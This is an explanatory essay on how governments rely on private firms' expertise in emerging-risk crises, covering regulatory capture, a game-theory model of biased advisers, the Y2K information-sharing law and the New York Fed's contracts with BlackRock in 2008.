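# How Governments Draw on Private-Sector Expertise in Emerging-Risk Crises

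## Why governments need outside expertise when a new risk appears

Governments sometimes have to respond to a danger before they understand it. The people who understand it best often work for private firms, such as the company that wrote the software, drilled the well or makes the vaccine. Since the late 1990s, officials have relied on such firms to deal with the Y2K computer bug, a banking collapse, two pandemics, an oil spill, repeated cyberattacks and, in 2026, AI systems that can break into computer networks. In each case the firms had their own interests, because some had helped create the danger and others earned money from the response.

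### Emerging risks and the people who understand them

An emerging risk is a danger that is new or newly recognised and has no tested response. This is close to the definition in *Emerging risk*, a short statement by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based body that studies how organisations handle risk. The IRGC definition covers new risks and familiar ones that appear in a new setting, where nobody understands the problem well enough to be confident that a given response will work.

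IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) divide emerging risks into three types. Some come from products whose effects nobody has had time to observe, such as those of synthetic biology. Others come from systems so tightly connected that a fault in one part has surprising effects elsewhere. The third type comes from established technologies whose surroundings have changed, as when infrastructure ages or its operators grow complacent. For all three types, early estimates of likelihood and loss can mislead because there is little past experience to base them on.

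According to the guidelines, though, one risk manager may know how to handle a danger that another has never met. In a crisis, the person who understands the risk is often a firm's engineer, while an official has to make the decision. This is known as information asymmetry, where one party, here usually the firm, knows more than the other about the decision at hand. Governments could narrow the gap by keeping their own specialists in every field, but that is expensive. IRGC's *Enhancing the effectiveness of public sector governance of emerging risks* (2013) lists the allocation of scarce resources among the difficulties governments face, alongside issues that may only materialise in the long term.

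A firm does not always know the answer, or act on what it knows. The IRGC guidelines give the example of Kodak, whose engineers had developed digital photography as early as the 1970s. Its managers, comfortable with their profits from film, held the technology back, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. Commercial interest could also keep a firm from sharing what it knows with a government.

A conflict of interest is a private stake that could bias someone's advice or decision on a public matter. An expert with such a stake has a conflict even if the advice turns out to be honest and correct. Finding a conflict therefore doesn't show that the advice was bad, but it does give officials a reason to check it.

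### Regulatory capture and the informed buyer

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the firms it deals with instead of the public. George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, thought that industries normally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper that quotes him, lists rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources in a few firms as conditions that make capture more likely, but it doesn't call all regulation futile or malign. Most emerging risks involve at least the first two conditions.

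The usual explanation of regulatory capture starts from unequal stakes. A rule may be worth billions to a handful of companies and a few pounds to each member of the public, so the companies turn up to every meeting. Officials hear their side most often, take their figures because there are no others, and may hope to work for them later. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. It also argues that groups outside the regulated industry could capture an AI regulator, including hospitals, law firms, schools and media companies with something to lose from AI.

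Scholars disagree about how broadly to define regulatory capture. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó has used the term for any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, almost every government that took a firm's advice in a crisis was captured, so the term can't separate good arrangements from bad ones. The narrower definition, which *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, requires that the regulator advance the industry's interests over the public's, which is harder to prove. The paper's example is a document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, urged European regulators to read the category of "high-risk" AI narrowly. The document is evidence of lobbying, but showing capture would also require evidence that the regulators gave way and that the public was worse off for it.

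The main defence that writers on public contracting propose is the informed buyer, a public body with enough expertise of its own to specify, judge and supervise what it buys. The idea owes most to Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, who called it the "smart buyer". Kelman explains in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a government must be able to work out what it needs and on what terms, pick the right supplier, and manage the contract after signing it, but need not know how to make the product.

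Governments regularly fail at this. In *Contracting Fairness*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Kettl (2016) reviewed the federal programmes that government auditors considered most prone to waste and fraud. By his count, half of the 32 areas suffered from poor contract management. One example was US Investigative Services, a company that carried out background checks on federal employees. Part of its pay depended on how many security clearances it approved rather than on the quality of its judgement, so it had a reason to hurry. Investigators later found that it had certified unfinished checks as complete.

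Governments need to be skilled buyers even when firms compete for their contracts. In *Sharing Power*, his earlier book on contracting, Kettl found that government rarely buys in truly competitive markets and has more trouble the worse the market is. The market for expertise on an emerging risk is close to the worst case, since perhaps two or three firms can do the work and no one has bought it before.

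### Five ways to obtain expertise

Governments facing an emerging risk have five main ways to get at private knowledge, and they often combine them.

- They can buy services, as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did when it hired the asset manager BlackRock in 2008. The typical weakness is that a buyer who lacks the expertise to do the work may also lack the expertise to judge it.
- They can bring people into government, either as employees or by secondment, a temporary placement of a firm's employee inside government (or the reverse). These people may still have ties to their old employer, or expect to return to it.
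- They can consult an advisory body, a group of outside experts that gives advice but does not decide. In a narrow field the best-qualified members are often the ones with industry ties.
- They can set up channels for sharing information. Firms worry that what they share will come back as a lawsuit, so governments may offer legal protection for sharing: a rule that shields firms from lawsuits, competition law or disclosure when they share information about a risk. Even then, the firm usually chooses what to pass on.
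- They can leave the firm to act under supervision, as the US government did when BP kept control of its blown-out well in 2010. The supervisors then depend on the firm for the very facts they would need in order to overrule it.

### What an emergency does to the safeguards

Competing bids, time to check the work, and disclosure normally protect a government that relies on outsiders, but a crisis weakens all three at once.

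Rival bids lower the price and show officials what other suppliers think is possible, which the winning firm might not tell them. But a tender takes months, and when the need is urgent, procurement law in many countries lets officials award a non-competitive contract, meaning one for which they invite no rival bids. Governments also lose bargaining power in a worldwide shortage. A government's power over a supplier depends on how many other suppliers it could turn to and how much of the supplier's income it provides, and in a shortage every other government is trying to buy from the same few firms.

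Officials also find it harder to check proposals. They can normally compare a proposal with past work or ask a second expert, but with an emerging risk there may be no past work, and the scientific picture can change within weeks. Governments often leave disclosure until last, sometimes for good reasons, since publishing a software flaw helps attackers and publishing a list of weak banks can start a run on them. As a result, the public cannot see who is advising whom at a time when competition and checking are also weaker.

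Delay also leads to deaths and financial losses, so officials need not insist on the full procedure while the danger spreads. A more practical aim is to postpone safeguards instead of dropping them, which is possible only if somebody prepares for it at the start. Accountability after the fact requires a named decision-maker, a record of what that person knew and who had advised them, an independent audit, and a remedy if the audit finds fault, such as repayment, a penalty or a change in the rules.

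The named decision-maker is probably the easiest of these to lose. The IRGC guidelines recommend a "conductor" to coordinate everyone involved in an emerging risk, but coordinating people doesn't make someone accountable for the decision. Kettl warned in his testimony that the more a government relies on third parties, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what. When a contract fails, the seller can blame the specification, the buyer can blame the seller, and both can say the event was unprecedented.

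### How much a biased adviser can tell

All five arrangements involve listening to someone with a stake in the outcome. Game theory offers a way to work out how much an official can learn from such a person. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. (Kono and Kandori, in a 2021 corrigendum, repaired some incorrect steps in the proof; the theorem itself was right.)

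Suppose the severity of a danger is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows *t* and the official does not. The official wants the size of the response, *y*, to equal *t*, and has a loss of (*y* − *t*)². The adviser wants the response to exceed *t* by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because the adviser's firm sells part of it, and has a loss of (*y* − *t* − *b*)². The adviser's message affects these losses only through the official's response. The official knows *b* but cannot check what the adviser says.

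Complete honesty can't last under these conditions, because if the official believed every report, the adviser would report *t* + *b* and get exactly the response the firm wanted. In a 2025 lecture on the model, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor describes an adviser who favours military intervention but, instead of admitting this, says that the conflict is very serious.

A vaguer kind of report can survive. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", depending on whether *t* is below or above some dividing point *x*. An official who hears "low" knows that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, and the best response is the midpoint, *x*/2. After "high" it is (1 + *x*)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to lie, the two responses must be equally attractive when the severity is exactly *x*. This happens when the adviser's preferred response, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between them:

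*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The dividing point has to be above zero, so two messages are credible only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the official learns nothing and should ignore the adviser.

If *b* = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3, and the official responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". An adviser who sees a severity of 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. Without advice, the official would always choose 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The two messages reduce that error to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. So the adviser still removes more than 60 per cent of the error, even though the official knows the adviser is biased and cannot check the advice.

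A firm that gains from a big response is more informative when it says the danger is small. Its "low" message narrows the severity to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. If a firm instead wants a small response, perhaps because it caused the problem, its warnings are more informative than its reassurances.

A firm can credibly give an official more detailed reports only when their interests are closer. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of slides on the model, gives a formula for where the dividing points between messages fall. It implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so three messages are possible only if *b*, the gap between the two sides' interests, is below 1/12. Vagueness hurts the firm as well as the official. In this version of the model, the firm's expected loss is always the official's plus *b*², so both would be better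 off if the firm could make itself believable. Firms therefore have their own reason to accept outside checks.

The official could also let the firm decide. The firm would choose *t* + *b*, and the official's loss would be *b*², or 0.01 in the example, compared with 0.031 from listening. Nannicini (2014), in *Government 2005*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, states the general result that delegation works better than any such conversation when the bias is not too large. This result assumes that the firm already knows *t*. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied experts who choose what to find out. An expert who will make the decision investigates only what serves the expert, while one who has to persuade somebody else may have reason to gather information useful to both, because the listener discounts anything else. In those cases, asking for advice works better than delegating. Their model seems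 to fit emerging risks better, because much of the knowledge about them doesn't exist yet.

Most of what the basic model leaves out makes its predictions about advice too pessimistic. The largest omission is verification. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the basic model with a separate line of theory in which experts can withhold information but can't lie, because others can check their claims. Governments can partly check test results and engineering logs, if they employ someone who can read them. The model also omits reputation. An adviser who expects the government to ask for advice again has a reason to tell the truth now, though that reason is weaker in a crisis that may never recur.

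Rival advisers can help an official get the truth. In one case Wolitzky describes, the official threatens to do something both advisers would hate if their reports differ, and both then tell the truth. He says the assumption isn't necessarily realistic, and a government in a crisis could hardly threaten to respond badly on purpose. Rivals from the same industry may also share the same bias. His slides include a more usable result, about a seller who has two products and wants to sell either one. Buyers can't trust the seller on whether to buy, but they can trust the seller on which product is better. In the worked example, this advice raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off.

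The model is too optimistic because it assumes that the official knows exactly how biased the adviser is. In practice, officials learn this from disclosure, which governments tend to suspend in emergencies.

### Questions for comparing cases

A software fault and a pandemic have little in common technically, but the arrangements governments made for them can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

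- Who held the knowledge? It might have been one firm, several competing firms, or nobody yet.
- Who decided, on paper and in practice? An official who signs whatever the adviser drafts has the formal power and little else.
- What limited conflicts of interest? Possible answers include disclosure, a ban on certain work, a second source of advice, or nothing at all.
- What resulted, at what cost, and how much of it was due to the arrangement? Some dangers would have turned out mild anyway.
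- What capacity remained in government afterwards? Kettl warned that heavy reliance on contractors for long-term missions can erode a government's own ability to carry them out, and a government that has lost that ability starts the next crisis knowing less.

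## Sharing information about the year 2000 computer bug

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, began in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer storage was expensive and programmers saved money by writing years with two digits, so that 1966 became 66. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1966 by subtraction would get 33 in 1999 (99 minus 66) but minus 66 in 2000 (00 minus 66). Programmers could widen every year to four digits, or use "windowing", which makes a program read low numbers as years from 2000 onwards and high numbers as years before it. Either way, they first had to find the dates, and the US Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check. The problem could also affect embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment, and often nobody knew which of these kept track of the date.

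### Why firms said little

No government could have inspected all these systems. Private companies owned most of them, and many organisations had no complete list of their own computers. Even the US Department of Defense did not know how many critical systems it had. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that top-down regulation was impractical in the time available, except in industries such as finance that were already highly regulated. Firms were also making repairs so quickly that most information about their readiness was out of date by the time it appeared.

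Firms knew more than the government about their own systems, but they depended on one another. A bank needed to know whether the telephone company was ready, and the telephone company needed to know whether the power would stay on. But lawyers were advising firms not to answer such questions. John Koskinen, who led the federal response, writes in *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020) that almost as soon as he started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him that companies feared antitrust (competition-law) charges if they exchanged information with rivals, and lawsuits if anything they said proved wrong.

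### The President's Council

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with Koskinen as its chair. The Council oversaw the work of federal agencies, but it could only encourage private firms. Koskinen asked each agency to send someone with the authority to make decisions on the spot, and he persuaded independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve to join.

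In one afternoon, the members listed 25 areas outside the federal government where computer failures would do serious harm. For each one, a federal agency ran a working group with the sector's national trade associations. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the electricity, oil and gas industries. Many associations objected at first, saying that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never organised operations. The groups eventually worked with more than 250 organisations, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of lessons by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

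The associations surveyed their members, and the Council published four summaries of the results in 1999. Oil and gas companies worried that the public would panic if they admitted they were only 40 per cent finished. Koskinen told them that people would believe such a figure, because an industry willing to lie would say it was done. Some of the published news was bad, including an October 1999 survey that found only half of the country's 2,700 emergency call centres ready, as Route Fifty reported in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999).

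These surveys relied on what firms said about themselves. The government could check its own systems more thoroughly, using internal auditors, outside contractors and GAO. The main federal agencies reported that 21 per cent of their critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9 per cent in December 1999.

Clinton set up an Information Coordination Center for the date change itself. Agencies, states and some 750 localities rated their services green for normal, yellow for reduced or red for significantly reduced. Eleven private organisations, most of them trade associations, gathered reports from sectors such as electricity, airlines and pharmaceuticals. Willemssen (2000) judged that the system generally worked as expected in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO testimony with the same title as the later review. Staff also followed up rumours, and the Food and Drug Administration found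 that one reported failure of a hospital dispensing system was false. But the government could not force companies to report, and Koskinen said on 3 January that some were probably having minor problems and keeping quiet about them.

### How the 1998 Act worked

Koskinen told Congress that if it did only one thing about Y2K, it should limit the legal risk of sharing information. Trial lawyers and others opposed limits on liability, but there was no time for the usual hearings and debate, so the bill needed unanimous consent. Clinton signed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) on 19 October.

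The Act's broadest protection covered any "year 2000 statement", meaning almost any communication about a system's ability to handle the date change, including plans, test results and fixes. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to prove that it was material and that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive, or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. This required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally require, so firms faced little risk of liability for honest mistakes. A firm could also safely repeat someone else's statement if it believed the statement and made clear that it had not verified it.

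A second protection applied to "readiness disclosures", which were written statements that a firm issued about its own systems or products and labelled as readiness disclosures. Private claimants generally could not use a disclosure in court to prove that its contents were true. For example, if a software company disclosed that its billing program would fail, a customer could not use the disclosure to prove the defect. Judges could limit this protection if the company had acted in bad faith.

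The Act also suspended competition law for firms that worked together solely to prevent or correct Y2K failures, or to share information that would help. This exemption ended in July 2001. It did not cover boycotts, price fixing or deals to divide up a market, and the Act required courts to read the exemption narrowly.

Firms also had reason to withhold information from the government, because a regulator might use it against them. The Act let federal agencies label a request for voluntary information a "special year 2000 data gathering request". The agency then needed the firm's consent to release the answers under the Freedom of Information Act, pass them to anyone else or use them in a civil case. A regulator could still use the same facts if it obtained them through its other legal powers.

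Several things remained unprotected:

- Regulators could still bring enforcement cases over false statements, because the limits on liability and evidence applied only to other civil suits.
- In securities cases, the Act did not protect statements in official filings or in documents used to sell securities.
- Advertisements and sales offers to consumers had no protection in consumers' lawsuits. Companies selling Y2K repairs were protected for their sales claims only if they warned buyers that the Act might reduce their legal rights.
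- Contracts remained in force, and customers could still sue over a system that failed. A separate law, the Y2K Act of 1999, tried to discourage frivolous suits of that kind.

Congress also exempted the Council's working groups from the law that governs federal advisory committees. It instead required the Council to publish each group's members and each meeting's attendees, and to encourage open meetings where feasible. These disclosure rules were lighter, but they still let the public see which companies and associations were talking to officials.

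The Council credited the Act with opening up discussion. Large telecommunications companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences on the problems they had found and how to test for them. Most of the evidence for the Act's effect comes from people who had wanted it, and no one seems to have measured how much companies would have shared without it. In February 1999, four months after the signing, the Senate Special Committee still complained that companies disclosed as little as possible, and that many survey results had not reached the public or even the committee. The reasons companies gave most often were the risk of litigation and the loss of competitive advantage, and the Act did little about the second.

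### What it cost and what failed

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The consultancy Gartner put the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. Organisations had no common method of counting their spending, and some of it went on equipment they would soon have needed anyway.

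The failures were mostly small. A ground station that processed data from US intelligence satellites broke down and did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear alert systems failed at eight sites, in one case for more than two hours, which could have been dangerous in bad weather. About $50 million in payments to hospitals and other providers under Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, arrived a day late. The most widespread fault was probably in retail. More than 7,000 small merchants had not installed an upgrade to their credit-card software and charged customers twice in over 470,000 transactions.

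The official count of incidents was almost certainly too low. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, recorded none with the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a UN-backed coordinating body, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

In a September 2000 review, GAO attributed the good outcome to congressional oversight, including over 100 hearings in four years, and to central leadership and partnerships with industry. It relied largely on a meeting of 22 participants and on documents from agencies and other bodies that had worked on Y2K. GAO did not check whether the agencies' own lessons were valid or test whether a smaller programme would have done as well.

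### Were the repairs needed?

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that a much smaller programme would have been enough. In his view, governments and firms should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, dealing with faults as they appeared. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and critics considered the country badly prepared, yet it had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

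Quiggin also thought the evidence was clear before the deadline. Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would come during 1999, as systems began to process dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is a good argument against starting more repairs late in 1999, but a weaker one against the repairs organisations had already made, since those repairs may have prevented failures that year.

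Quiggin blamed incentives more than lobbying by the consultants who sold repairs. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and could be blamed or sued if something broke. A manager who recommended checking everything could always credit the checks when nothing happened.

Defenders of the programme first questioned critics' spending figures. Critics had said that the Italian government spent only £1.6 million. According to *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000), that paid only for running its coordination office and left out billions spent by departments and businesses. Russia did spend far less than Britain, but many organisations there had switched to manual methods or turned their clocks back, and still had equipment to replace.

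Their stronger reply was that late starters used tools and knowledge that others had paid for. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Automated tools instead cut it to a few cents. Early starters had also identified the embedded systems at risk, so late starters did not have to test everything again. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had lowered that estimate to 0.001 per cent.

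The Center argued less convincingly that countries spent roughly in proportion to their reliance on computers. Its own index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

Quiggin replied that Australia could have waited and borrowed the fixes too. That might have worked for Australia, but somebody had to develop the tools and do the first tests. A country that chose to wait in 1996 would also have risked paying more if prices rose as forecast. The double-charging merchants recovered quickly because their supplier had announced an upgrade almost a year earlier. If every firm had waited, they would all have needed help in the same few weeks, with fewer fixes ready.

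The claim that the programme succeeded is therefore partly true. Essential services kept running, and some of the repairs were clearly necessary. A manager at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, for instance, said that its tills would have stopped without them. Much of the checking of ordinary devices was probably wasted, though organisations could not be sure until somebody had tested them. Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the date change, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there had still been no serious evaluation.

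### A fixed deadline and a shared interest

Y2K was easier to cooperate on than most emerging risks. Everyone knew the date, which left time to plan and made it hard for managers to put the work off. Firms also had a direct interest in each other's success, since a company's repairs to its own computers were of limited use if its suppliers could not operate. Telecommunications companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed telecommunications, and power companies assessed both. Because the danger was a fault rather than an opponent, companies could describe flaws without helping anyone cause a failure.

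The deadline also gave people a reason to be honest about their readiness, because false claims might be exposed within months. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that national coordinators, who expected to be held responsible for the results, tended to be cautious and predicted outcomes more accurately than outsiders did.

A temporary law also suited the problem because the danger had an end date. The working groups' legal authority expired at the end of 2000, and the Act's protection for new statements ended in July 2001. By then, members of Congress had proposed a Cyber Security Information Act, modelled in many respects on the 1998 law, to encourage companies to share information about threats with no end date. Congress later passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which again combined limits on liability with an exemption from competition law.

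## The New York Fed and BlackRock in the 2008 financial crisis

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had one weekend to act, compared with the almost two years' notice officials had for Y2K. The Bank is one of 12 regional Reserve Banks that, with a Board of Governors in Washington, make up the US central bank, the Federal Reserve or "Fed". Late on Thursday 13 March, the investment bank Bear Stearns told the New York Fed that without an emergency loan it would probably file for bankruptcy the next day. The New York Fed lent $12.9 billion, through JPMorgan Chase, to keep Bear Stearns open until Monday while officials looked for a buyer.

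Only JPMorgan was willing to make a binding offer for Bear Stearns. On Sunday JPMorgan's chief executive said the merger would be possible only if certain mortgage-related assets came off Bear Stearns's books, and the New York Fed agreed to lend up to $30 billion against them. In September the New York Fed began a larger rescue, of the insurer American International Group (AIG), and by the end of the year it was financing nearly $80 billion of assets that its own staff could not value or manage.

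### Why the Bank lacked the skills

In normal times the New York Fed lent to banks against familiar collateral and traded government bonds with a group of approved dealers. Bear Stearns and AIG had much more complicated assets, including mortgage-backed securities and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Mortgage-backed securities pay investors out of the repayments on home loans. CDOs are backed by pools of bonds, loans or other assets, which in 2008 were often mortgages. The value of these securities depended on how many borrowers would default, and few investors were buying them. By the end of October 2008, one set of CDOs with a face value of $62.1 billion had an estimated market value of $29.3 billion.

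The law allowed the New York Fed to make emergency loans only if it was satisfied with the security for them, so it needed someone other than the sellers to judge what the assets were worth. The Reserve Banks did not have enough expertise to do this themselves and hired firms instead, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit that Congress ordered after the crisis.

Keeping such experts on staff would have been hard to justify before 2008. Brown (2011) told Congress in testimony about the audit, *Federal Reserve System*, that no Reserve Bank had used this emergency power to lend since the Great Depression.

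### The Maiden Lane companies

The New York Fed set up three companies to buy and hold the assets. It lent each company most of the purchase price, and JPMorgan or AIG put up the rest and agreed to take the first losses. The figures below come from the New York Fed's online account of the deals, *Maiden Lane Transactions*.

| Company | Assets it bought in 2008 | New York Fed loan | First losses fell on | Net gain by the end |
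|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiden Lane | About $30 billion of Bear Stearns securities, loans and derivatives | $28.8 billion | JPMorgan, up to $1.15 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Maiden Lane II | $20.5 billion of mortgage-backed securities from AIG's insurance subsidiaries | $19.5 billion | AIG, up to $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Maiden Lane III | $29.3 billion of CDOs whose value AIG had guaranteed | $24.3 billion | AIG, up to $5 billion | $6.6 billion |

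The third company, Maiden Lane III, dealt with the greatest threat to AIG's cash. AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance, on CDOs that other institutions owned. As the CDOs lost value, AIG had to hand over more and more collateral. Maiden Lane III bought the CDOs, and in return the owners cancelled the contracts. The owners kept the collateral, which together with the purchase price gave them the CDOs' full face value.

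The asset manager BlackRock worked for all three companies. BlackRock and the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the Bear Stearns assets met the Bank's conditions, including that no mortgage loan be more than 30 days overdue. BlackRock also helped select the AIG assets and estimated their value. It then managed the portfolios from day to day, negotiated with other parties and sold assets. The New York Fed kept the final say over strategy. It told BlackRock to get the loans repaid without disturbing the markets, and for the first portfolio it banned transactions that would create new exposure to shares, commodities, foreign currencies or low-rated debt.

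The valuations were probably the most sensitive part of the job. The purchase price for the two AIG companies came from BlackRock's estimates, whereas the price for Bear Stearns came from that firm's own books. The Bank chose BlackRock partly because it had already studied the AIG assets for AIG and could start at once. But the Bank was therefore relying for its price on a firm that had recently worked for AIG, the company the Bank was rescuing. Reserve Banks also generally paid investment managers a percentage of a portfolio's value, which could give a manager a reason to prefer a high estimate. GAO found no case in which a contractor's conflict of interest had compromised a programme's aims.

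### What the auditors found about competition

From 2008 to 2010 the Reserve Banks, mainly New York, awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million for their emergency programmes. The ten largest accounted for 74 per cent of the money. Almost two-thirds of the contracts, including eight of the ten largest, were non-competitive, and the non-competitive contracts accounted for 79 per cent of the fees. The largest competitive contract was worth $26.6 million. Morgan Stanley earned $108.4 million from the largest contract overall, for advice on AIG. BlackRock earned $107.6 million from the first Maiden Lane company and $181.8 million from all three, more than a quarter of the value of all 103 contracts. Ernst & Young's largest contract, mostly for checking AIG's affairs, was worth $70.9 million.

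All this was within the Bank's rules. The regulation that governs purchasing by federal agencies does not apply to the New York Fed, which is legally a private corporation. The Bank's own policy allowed non-competitive contracts in urgent circumstances. It did not require staff to approach several firms first, and it set no limit on how long the contracts could last. Federal agencies generally must approach several firms even in urgent cases, and their urgent contracts generally may not exceed a year. The Bank's longest and most expensive contracts were non-competitive, ran for more than two years and in some cases could have run for ten. Officials said that they could end these contracts early and that reopening some to competition would have brought little benefit.

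Urgency explains the first few weeks better than the later years. In late 2008 the Fed decided to buy mortgage-backed securities on a huge scale to bring down mortgage rates. The New York Fed invited bids, awarded contracts in as little as four weeks, and hired four investment managers on identical terms. It held another competition when the programme changed. A government body or a government-backed company guaranteed these securities, so they were easier to handle than Bear Stearns's loans. Even so, the New York Fed could perhaps have hired BlackRock for the first months of Maiden Lane and invited bids for the rest.

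Some firms had important roles but no contract with the New York Fed. Two clearing banks processed emergency loans to securities dealers, and Reserve Bank officials did not know what fees they charged. A group of companies led by JPMorgan designed an entire programme to support money market funds, presented it to the New York Fed and chose which of them would run it, but nobody signed up to use it.

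GAO made seven recommendations, and GAO later recorded what the Fed did about each.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Seek as much competition as possible in an emergency, end non-competitive contracts when the emergency ends, and document efforts to promote competition | New purchasing guidelines for Reserve Banks in June 2013 |
| Use the experience of the crisis when reviewing conflict rules for staff | New limits on share ownership in July 2011 |
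| Complete a full policy on contractors' conflicts of interest | New York Fed purchasing policy in August 2013 |
| Give staff clearer guidance on restricting loans to riskier borrowers | Fixed terms in the 2020 programmes, with no discretion for staff |
| Plan how to track possible losses across all emergency programmes | Loss estimates across the 2020 programmes |
| Set out how the Board will document its reasons for using its emergency powers | A rule in December 2015 |
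| Specify which decisions need the Board's approval or advice | Still open when GAO last asked, in June 2021 |

GAO counts the third recommendation as implemented. But the changes it describes, a time limit on emergency contracts and a clause letting the Bank end them, have more to do with competition than with conflicts of interest.

### What BlackRock's fee amounted to

BlackRock's $107.6 million in fees for the first Maiden Lane portfolio was about 0.36 per cent of the $30 billion the assets cost. The purchase closed in June 2008 and the fee figure runs to the end of 2010, so the annual rate was about 0.14 per cent. The same calculation gives roughly 0.06 per cent a year for Maiden Lane II and 0.08 per cent for Maiden Lane III. These rates are approximate because the portfolios changed in size and value. The first portfolio also included commercial property loans and derivatives, which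 probably took more work than securities alone.

The New York Fed had trouble judging whether such fees were fair. Its staff compared proposals with what other institutions paid, but could not always find a similar portfolio. They made counter-offers on some of the large non-competitive contracts and got the fees down. The Maiden Lane companies paid their contractors out of the portfolios' income before repaying the New York Fed, so the fees reduced what it received.

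### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

BlackRock managed similar assets for other clients, whose interests could differ from the New York Fed's. Someone who knew what the New York Fed was about to buy or sell could also profit from that information. The New York Fed had never used contractors on this scale and had no full policy for such conflicts, so its lawyers negotiated protections contract by contract.

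Information barriers were the main safeguard against conflicts of interest. Contracts could require a firm to put its Fed team on a separate floor or in another building, restrict access to confidential files and monitor emails. When KPMG later inspected contractors for the New York Fed, it found that some relied on existing barriers instead of building new ones around the Fed's work. Some contractors also needed tighter controls on their computer systems.

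Trading limits were meant to stop contractors' employees from buying or selling the kinds of assets the programmes dealt in. KPMG found that some firms needed to review these limits to be surer that nobody was trading improperly.

Other contract terms required firms to report conflicts, request any necessary waivers and talk to their own compliance staff before taking on certain new work. The Bank had no written guidance on which terms to include, and it asked few contractors for a written plan for managing conflicts. In December 2008 it wrote to 13 contractors, asking them to disclose any conflicts and explain how they would manage them. Five replied in writing, and only a few of those included a detailed plan. One firm, which held assets for several programmes, reported no conflicts. That month, an affiliate of the firm began borrowing from one of the programmes. The Bank's ethics officer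 learned of this two years later, when the Board published the borrowers' names. Bank staff said that the firm had information barriers and that its work, which was mainly administrative, carried little risk.

On-site reviews should have caught such problems, but the Bank had few people to do them and did not ask audit firms for bids until June 2009. Some of KPMG's reviews took place 12 to 14 months into a contract, when banks and companies were already using the programmes less. In several cases, serious breaches of contract had gone unnoticed until then.

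The New York Fed handled BlackRock mainly through early and frequent conversations. These satisfied staff that BlackRock's barriers were adequate, so they did not ask the firm for a plan specific to the Fed's work. The Richmond Fed took a simpler approach. When it needed a firm to value assets for a possible rescue of Bank of America, it ruled out BlackRock because Bank of America owned a large stake in the firm.

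### The Bank's own staff

The New York Fed's code of conduct banned employees from holding certain investments in banks, but it did not specifically ban investments in other companies the Fed might rescue, such as AIG. A federal criminal law partly filled this gap. It generally bars employees from working on a matter in which they have a financial interest, unless they receive a waiver.

On 19 September 2008, three days after the Board authorised the AIG rescue, the New York Fed's president gave a waiver to a senior official who had investments in AIG and General Electric, another company that received help. The ethics officer had recommended the waiver because the official's work was critical and the investments made up less than 5 per cent of the official's holdings. Selling them might also have broken securities law, since the official had inside information. The official could give advice,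 but the president would make the final decisions.

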